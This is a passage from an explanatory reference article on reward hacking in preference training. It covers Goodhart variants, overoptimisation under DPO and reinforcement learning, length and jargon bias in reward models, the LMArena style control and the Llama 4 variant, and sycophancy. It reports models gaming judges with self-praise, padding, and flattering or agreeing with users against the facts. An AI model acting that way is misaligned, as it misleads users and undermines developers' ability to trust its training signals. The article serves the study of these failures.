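*Regressional* Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose that quality and error are independent, each follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and they vary equally. An answer with a score of 2 then has an average quality of 1 and an average error of 1. In general, the expected quality is the score multiplied by

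Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the variance of the error is a third of the variance of quality, a score of 2 corresponds to an average quality of 1.5. The score overstates quality, but higher scores still mean higher quality on average, so this mechanism alone can't produce a decline.

The result depends on very large errors being rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) argue in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tails of the error distribution determine whether heavy optimisation is useless or harmful. If very large errors are common enough, the highest-scoring answers may owe their scores almost entirely to error.

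*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces answers unlike those on which the measure worked. For example, the reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which held among ordinary answers, and then apply this pattern to answers far longer than any in its training data. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason gold scores fall, and they link it to the coefficient b. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller b because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

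*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without causing it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If apologies happened to accompany better answers in the training data, the reward model could reach a low loss by rewarding them, but adding an apology would not improve an answer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this would look much like regressional Goodhart.

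*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent that deliberately games the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### How a weaker penalty magnifies errors

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how much true reward a model loses by training on a proxy. They assume that training reaches the exact optimum, with its factor of exp(score/β) for each answer. Since the score is the true reward r\* plus an error e, this factor splits in two:

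exp(score/β) = exp(r\*/β) · exp(e/β).

The first part is what training on the true reward would have done, and the second part is the distortion. The resulting loss of true reward is

Cov[ r\*, w · (1 − exp(e/β) / E\*[exp(e/β)]) ].

The covariance is over the reference model's answers. The weight w is exp(r\*/β) divided by its average, and E\* is an average over the answers of a model trained on the true reward. If the reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, the bracket is zero and nothing is lost, so errors matter only when they differ between answers.

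In an invented case, the reference model gives a sound answer 99% of the time and a flawed one 1% of the time. The sound answer has a true reward of 1 and the flawed one 0, but the reward model scores them 1 and 2. With β = 1, training raises the share of flawed answers to about 3%. The share is 7% with β = 0.5, 60% with β = 0.2, and over 99% with β = 0.1. As β falls, the loss of true reward grows slowly, then abruptly, and levels off once nearly every answer is flawed. The exponential determines how strongly training favours an overrated answer, but the loss can't exceed the difference in true reward between the best and worst answers.

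Real training may not get this far. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rewards achieved by three methods with the best attainable at each KL divergence, on summarisation and safety. Best-of-N came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt) fell well short.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained this way could still be overoptimized. They used the Reddit summaries to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They measured how often OpenAI's GPT-4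 preferred each model's summary to the one in the dataset.

With all three methods, the win rate rose to a peak and then fell as β got smaller and the models moved further from the reference model. Models with weak penalties often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, so repeating the same comparisons too many times did not cause the decline. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and IPO deteriorated less than the other two methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

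Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training problem is under-constrained. The DPO loss depends only on how far the model favours each winning answer over the losing one, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as researchers have observed in practice. The freed probability must go to answers that no rater compared. However, some of the fall in probability accompanied better summaries, and performance declined only past a certain point.

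Whether to call this reward hacking depends on what counts as the proxy. Rafailov and colleagues say the term is not well defined for methods of this kind. But if the proxy is the model's own implicit reward, the method can be hacked in Skalse and colleagues' sense, since training may raise that reward while true quality falls. In the experiments, how accurately the implicit reward sorted winners from losers was only weakly related to how good the summaries were. However, the evidence for lower quality comes from GPT-4's judgments, which may not match what raters would prefer.

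### More data, ensembles and fresh comparisons

Collecting more comparisons moves the peak further out, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew in line with √(log M), which accounted for 97% to 99% of its variation. When they made the simulated rater inconsistent, so that about a third of the labels changed, √(log M) still accounted for 95% to 96% of the variation, though log M then fitted about as well.

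If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how far to optimise, in which the permitted KL divergence grows roughly with log M. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or reinforcement learning.

Another remedy, proposed in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, the others probably won't all overrate it too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the loss from using a proxy at a rate of 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble roughly halves the bound on the loss. The proof assumes that the reward models' errors average out to zero. But reward models trained on the same comparisons may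 all have learned to reward apologies, and averaging them would not remove that error. In the title of a later study, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the trained model's own answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b·d·ln k to the gold score. In the invented reinforcement learning example above, using two rounds instead of one would raise the score at d = 2.72 from 0.82 to about 1.38. The estimate depends on a and b staying the same in every round, which nobody had checked, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. But the method addresses extremal Goodhart directly, because raters see the unfamiliar answers produced by optimisation.

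Wang and colleagues survey many other methods, most of which either limit how far training can change the model or reshape the reward so that very high scores count for less. They conclude that neither approach is enough alone, because limiting optimisation does not fix an unreliable reward and a reshaped reward can still fail under enough optimisation.

### AI judges and rubrics as rewards

Replacing the reward model with an AI judge and a written rubric changes which errors a model can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and random noise. The biases include higher scores for answers that are long, use flattery or claim to be correct. Hacking then means that training increases the bias term rather than the true reward.

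Models have already exploited some of these biases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier project in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work to their answers. The researchers then added rubric criteria that penalised such tricks, but this only works for tricks that someone has noticed.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) adapts the gold-model experiment to AI judges. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions with one judge, and had a stronger "gold" judge grade their answers to questions outside the training set. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. To counter this, the researchers left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model never had a fixed list of criteria to exploit. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best,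 and scores on the full rubric stayed close to those from ordinary training.

Random omission can't help with something missing from the whole rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair defects in the rubrics before training. It cites findings that models trained on rubrics can meet the criteria as written while the overall quality of their answers declines. The stronger judge in such experiments is also a language model, and it will miss any bias it shares with the weaker judge.

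### Simulated raters and human error

Gao and colleagues make overoptimisation measurable by replacing human raters with a gold model whose scores are correct by definition. These scores are therefore free of the fatigue, inconsistency and hasty judgements that can affect human ratings. They acknowledge a second source of overoptimisation that their experiment can't capture, the mismatch between raters' labels and what people want. They also note that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to people. If the gold model and its proxies share errors, the experiment could understate how far a proxy departs from human raters.

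The evidence of a gap is strong for the first of the three comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues showed that a reward model's scores can rise while approval in new human ratings falls, and the simulated experiments showed the same pattern in detail.

There is little sign in this case that raters would have judged differently if they had been better informed. A rater can read a short Reddit post and its summary in full, and needs no expertise to reject "pls halp". But Stiennon and colleagues did not ask raters to judge again with more time, and the comparison does not apply to Gao and colleagues' experiment.

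The third comparison, with the developers' intention, also shows little gap. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters carefully after an earlier OpenAI project had found that raters and researchers meant different things by a good summary. These raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The garbled summaries are therefore reward hacking whichever of the three we take as the true reward.

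## Longer and more heavily formatted answers

Raters often choose a longer answer over a shorter one, or a list over a paragraph, whereas hardly anyone would choose the garbled Reddit summaries. When a trained model writes too much, its reward model may therefore have learned a real preference, exaggerated it, or both. Researchers noticed early that preference training makes answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length.

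### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack takes its comparisons from upvotes on technical questions. RLCD is a synthetic set in which a language model wrote one answer under a prompt for good answers and another under a prompt for bad ones, and the first is labelled the better one. Training raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

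To isolate the effect of length, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each bin. If training had only made answers longer, a 120-token answer would score the same before and after, and the whole gain would come from the shift towards longer bins. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so length accounted for 98% of the gain and other changes for 2%. Other changes accounted for 27% of the gain on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length. The 2% figure is shaky because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, the WebGPT figure was 15%.

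Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and trained on length alone:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens earned 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won against the model from before training.

| Comparisons | Trained on the reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of 8 untrained answers |
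|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The judges were language models standing in for people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may themselves favour length. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on length did, yet won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused the difference. Repetitive padding is unlikely under the reference model, so the penalty would push the model to reach the target length with more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, answers on these two datasets grew longer still, and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

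The comparisons favoured length only mildly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the recorded choice 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among several answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues traced this to training, during which the models' confidence stayed low on most comparisons and rose on a minority in which the longer answer had usually won. When the models were confident but wrong, they had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

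Balancing the data, so that longer answers won and lost equally often, had mixed results. On Stack, the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 53%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

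A small β magnifies even a mild preference, so a model may give longer answers after training even if its reward model does not exaggerate raters' preference for length. Suppose the reward model had learned exactly that raters choose the longer of two WebGPT answers 55.7% of the time. An ideal model trained with Singhal and colleagues' β of 0.04 would then give the longer of two initially equally likely answers more than 99% of the time. To find out whether the reward model exaggerates, researchers have to compare its scores with people's judgments of the same answers.

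### People and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. Answers written by different models differ in many ways at once, so the researchers built pairs that differ mainly in one. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, so that both versions would carry any traces of rewriting. In one pair about exercise, the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version has "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

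The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Three paid participants judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. Four reward models, trained on the same collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs. Only the vagueness pairs, which concerned research on language processing, needed expert judges, and the researchers judged those themselves.

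Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the percentage of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be highly miscalibrated. For example, if people prefer the list in 50 of 100 pairs and the reward model prefers it in the other 50, both skews are 50% but miscalibration is 100%.

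People chose the lengthened answer 33.7% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. Miscalibration was lower for structure than for the other four features. So the reward models had learned people's preference for lists fairly accurately, but they favoured length and jargon far more often than people did.

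The reward models' errors may have begun in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Jargon probably won partly because it tended to appear in answers that were better for other reasons. Once the rewriting had isolated jargon, people rejected it about four times in five, making this an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

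Later studies can use this design to tell a learned preference from an exaggerated one. They would change one feature, show the same pairs to people and the reward model, and measure the difference between their skews. However, about 90 pairs per feature remained after Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and split votes, so each human percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The gaps for length and jargon are much larger than that. Miscalibration on length is hard to interpret because most majorities were two to one, and even an excellent reward model would often disagree with such a narrow majority. The participants were also not the raters who had labelled the training data, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups.

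Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the excess preference by training the reward models further on pairs in which the losing answer had too much of a feature. Doing this for length, jargon and vagueness together cut the models' skew from 60.1% to 45.2% for length and from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon. Doing the same for structure reduced the models' preference for lists to below that of people, and the models' disagreement with people rose slightly.

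### Newer measurements of reward models

Length inflates the apparent gains more in some training runs than in others. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with two methods, GRPO and PPO, and had an AI judge compare each version with the model from before preference training. The GRPO version won 82.2% of comparisons, but only 72.7% after a statistical correction for length. The PPO version's win rate hardly changed, from 67.0% to 66.3%.

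Some recent reward models are biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about the same length (roughly 170 words) and a wordy correct answer of about 480 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, but all five showed a significant bias. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually preferred the wordy correct answer to the incorrect one. Several newer models penalised wordiness so much that they scored the short incorrect answer above the long correct one more often than not. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected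 it.

Other tests still find reward models that favour length and formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that can raise scores. For *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected LMArena votes in which people chose the shorter answer and it had no more formatting than the longer one. Five reward models gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 20% to 51% of these pairs.

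The test leaves out every pair in which the longer answer won, so those percentages don't measure exaggeration. Suppose voters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. A reward model that learned this perfectly would always score the longer answer higher, and so be wrong about every pair in the test. Liu and colleagues raised one model's agreement from 20% to 56% by editing the reward models' final layers. But an edit that made the model undervalue length would also raise agreement on these pairs.

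Correcting length alone can also make answers worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Its answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from their levels before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence tend to occur together in the data, so a model that can no longer raise its score with one may raise it with another. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers won't reveal this problem, because it appears only in the answers that the language model learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting such biases,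 and none reported enough evidence to rule out this problem.

### Style control on LMArena

LMArena ranks models by people's votes. It fits the Bradley–Terry formula to those votes, much as a developer fits a reward model, but it gives each model a single strength rather than scoring each answer. In 2024, some rankings puzzled observers. For example, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked alongside much larger ones.

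LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the ranking at the time, describes a correction called style control. It adds differences in style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · z).

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' strengths, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ gives the weight of each difference. The style features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is relative to the total. For length, it is

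(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B),

which LMSYS then normalises so that the weights are comparable. Before normalisation, the difference between 500 and 520 tokens is 0.02, whereas the difference between 20 and 40 tokens is 0.33. A single calculation estimates the strengths and the weights together, so a model whose answers win partly because they are long gets less credit for those wins.

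Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. Lists had 0.031, headers 0.024 and bold text 0.019. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer beats it about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

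The table shows ranks before and after the correction, for all prompts and for a selection of hard ones.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

These corrected ranks may not be the true ones. LMSYS points out that length may go together with quality, as when an answer to a reasoning question is longer because it sets out its steps. If people vote for those steps, style control credits part of their value to length instead of to the model. LMArena's later *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and the answer's emotional tone to the features that style control adjusts for.

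### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. In a launch statement that Willison quotes, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta released a different model for download. Interconnects' newsletter post *Llama 4* criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

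LMArena responded by changing its rules and publishing more than 2,000 of the variant's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Meta told reporters that the Llama 4 variant was optimised for chat and that the company experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. In the published contests, the variant wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AINews reported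 that when LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta may have used a reward model to tune the variant, but its high score came from people's votes, so it didn't need to exploit a reward model to earn that score. The score misled readers who took it as evidence about the model they could download, or about how useful a model is in general. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop in rank between them doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

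### Information or apparent effort

Voters may prefer longer answers because they contain information that voters want, such as more cases, an example or the steps of a calculation. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They told GPT-4o to make each answer longer and change nothing else, and people rejected about two thirds of the lengthened answers. If people liked length for its own sake, they should have preferred them.

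Raters may take length as a sign of effort or knowledge that they can't check. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A reader can see at once that an answer is short, but may have to look up a date to learn that it's false.

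The results on padding don't rule this out. A rater comparing two versions of the same answer side by side can see that the longer one adds nothing. But on LMArena, the longer answer usually comes from another model and makes additional claims, which a visitor would need time to check.

Asking raters to judge twice could separate the two explanations. Researchers would lengthen a short answer by the same amount with correct detail, equally plausible false detail, or repetition. Raters would judge first at their usual speed, then again with reliable sources. If they can recognise useful information, they should favour only the correct detail both times. If length stands in for effort, they should favour true and false detail alike at first, then turn against the false detail after checking it. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and markup, which could show whether length itself increases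 an answer's votes, but not whether voters would stand by their votes after checking the answers.

It remains uncertain whether raters would judge longer answers differently if they were better informed. Wu and Aji's results suggest that they would when the extra text contains errors. The gap between reward models and raters' fresh verdicts is better established, but it varies by feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models overvalued length and jargon but were about right on lists. When training exploits this overvaluation to produce padding that raters reject, it is reward hacking whichever true reward one chooses. The Llama 4 variant's score on LMArena could not differ from raters' verdicts in this way, because their votes determined it.

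The developers of several newer reward models selected their data to remove a preference for long answers, so they evidently did not want length alone to raise an answer's score. Meta built one variant to win votes and released another to the public, which suggests that it wanted more from its model than votes. If raters would still prefer lists after careful thought and the developers want plain paragraphs, the trained model's lists are a specification problem.

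## Agreement with the user and flattery

A model can also win approval through sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Early chatbots did this often. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. Claude 2 discussed a poem by John Donne as the work of Sylvia Plath because the user had called it hers, although it could name Donne as the author when asked.

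All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the comparisons themselves.

### What the comparisons reward

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of comparisons for helpfulness that Anthropic had gathered. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, concise or in line with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice from these features:

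P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight the model learned for that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that best predicted raters' preferences in every version of the analysis, though not always the top one. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time. Raters also favoured truthful answers, a preference that conflicts with favouring agreement only when the user is wrong.

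Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would prefer sycophantic answers to truthful ones, using 266 misconceptions such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. The sycophantic answer defends the belief and claims that NASA's cameras have filters that turn the sun white. One truthful answer says only that the belief doesn't seem right, while the other explains that the Earth's atmosphere scatters blue light. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

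Crowd workers also compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconceptions were harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so many of their errors probably happened because they couldn't tell which answer was true, rather than because they enjoyed agreement.

These percentages overstate how well ordinary flattery works. Each sycophantic answer was the one that another of Anthropic's reward models scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, and a bare correction gives a reader little explanation. The test shows how a reward model and raters respond to the most persuasive false answers the researchers could produce.

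Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or wrong attribution of a poem, but biased feedback and wrong attributions both became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed too. A preference for agreement in the data is therefore not enough to predict whether training will increase sycophancy.

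### When optimisation increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the condition under which this amplification occurs. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and set A = 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and A = 0 for one that corrects it. They use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a larger value means stronger optimisation. The formulas below use β for the KL coefficient itself, as in the rest of this reference.

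They assume that training reaches the exact optimum, with its factor of exp(r/β) for each answer. The average of A is the share of agreeing answers, and training changes it by

Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β),

where the covariance and the average are both over the reference model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger factors exp(r/β) than correcting ones. If p is the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ the average factor for agreeing answers and m₀ the average factor for correcting ones, the share afterwards is

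p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers agree with the user, that every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correcting answer 0, and that β = 0.5. Then m₁ = exp(2), or about 7.39, and m₀ = 1. The share of agreeing answers after training is 1.48/2.28, or about 65%.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, a much stronger preference than Sharma and colleagues found. A preference of 56% corresponds to a gap of 0.24. This smaller gap would raise the share of agreeing answers from 20% to only 29% with β = 0.5, but to 74% with β = 0.1.

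Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that hardly ever endorses false beliefs gives optimisation little to amplify. If only 0.1% of answers agree with the user, a gap of 1 with β = 0.5 raises that share to only 0.7%. But this protection depends on β, and with β = 0.1 the same gap would raise the share to 96%.

When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change in agreement is then roughly Cov(A, r)/β, and its direction depends only on what Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap:

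average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers.

Average rewards can mislead when optimisation is stronger, because a few very high scores may count for more than all the others. In an invented example, every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth, an unusually clear one, scores 3. The mean reward gap is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in favour of agreement. If 20% of answers agree at first, training with β = 2 raises the share to 23%. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.5, the share falls to about 4% because the clear corrections become much more frequent. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores.

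Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. The change in agreement is N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. This formula describes exactly what best-of-N selects, so it needs no assumption about how well training works.

### From raters' bias to the reward gap

A reward model can learn whether raters prefer agreement or correction only from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the probability P that a rater prefers the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). They measure rater bias as the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs. The average is 0 if raters are evenly split on every pair, and 1 if they choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time on every pair.

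This average equals the mean reward gap if the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly and the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons. In that case, if raters are biased towards responses that agree with the user, the reward model gives those responses a higher average score, and weak optimisation against that score makes the language model more sycophantic.

A reward model can give corrections a higher average score than agreeing answers even when raters prefer the agreeing answers in most comparisons. This can happen if raters mildly prefer most agreeing answers but strongly reject the worst flattery. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60,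 or about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

If real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap can be smaller than raters' bias, or even have the opposite sign. Shapira and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the shortfall is at most 0.22. A uniform preference of 56% gives a bias of 0.24, which is just large enough to guarantee that the reward gap has the same sign as the bias.

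The bias is towards the user rather than towards one side of an issue. Even when the comparison data includes as many users who hold an opinion as users who reject it, raters may favour the answer that agrees with each user. Balancing the opinions in the data would not remove such a bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. An agreeing answer may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong, or the rater may share the user's mistake. Based on the second reason, they conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, as happens when developers train on ratings from users.

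### The gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using prompts from the test questions that Sharma and colleagues had released. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, Shapira's team generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

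The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer instead of suggesting one.

Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts whose reward gap favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This may help explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues reported, since the same reward model can make a language model more sycophantic about some questions and less about others.

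The researchers instructed the model to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other. As they acknowledge, the two sets may therefore differ in confidence or warmth as well as agreement, and part of the gap may reflect how the reward models score style. Their random sample of prompts also includes one with no false belief to correct, in which the user suggests that the model's favourite colour is blue.

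Shapira and colleagues conclude from this work that sycophancy is "a feature of the preference distribution" and not a failure of reward modelling. Their experiment supports only the later part of that argument, from the reward gap to the model's behaviour. They collected no human judgements of the 128 answers, so the scores could reflect either the raters' bias or a mistake the reward models made in learning from the raters. In the mathematics, the reward model matches the raters because they assume unlimited data and capacity. They note that real reward models have neither, and that the resulting errors may change the predicted effects.

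### A penalty for agreement

The same theory yields a correction. On prompts with a false belief, developers would subtract a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer, with

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, and no penalty otherwise. In the first example above, λ = 0.5 × log 7.39 = 1. The penalty cancels the reward gap, and the share of agreeing answers returns from 65% to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the reference model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. So the penalty should remove the extra agreement while changing as little else as possible.

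They have not tested this penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The method needs a program that can recognise agreement, including implicit agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit that program's errors. It also requires a way to identify which beliefs are false. Because the penalty only returns agreement to its starting level, it would not remove any sycophancy the reference model already had.

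### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

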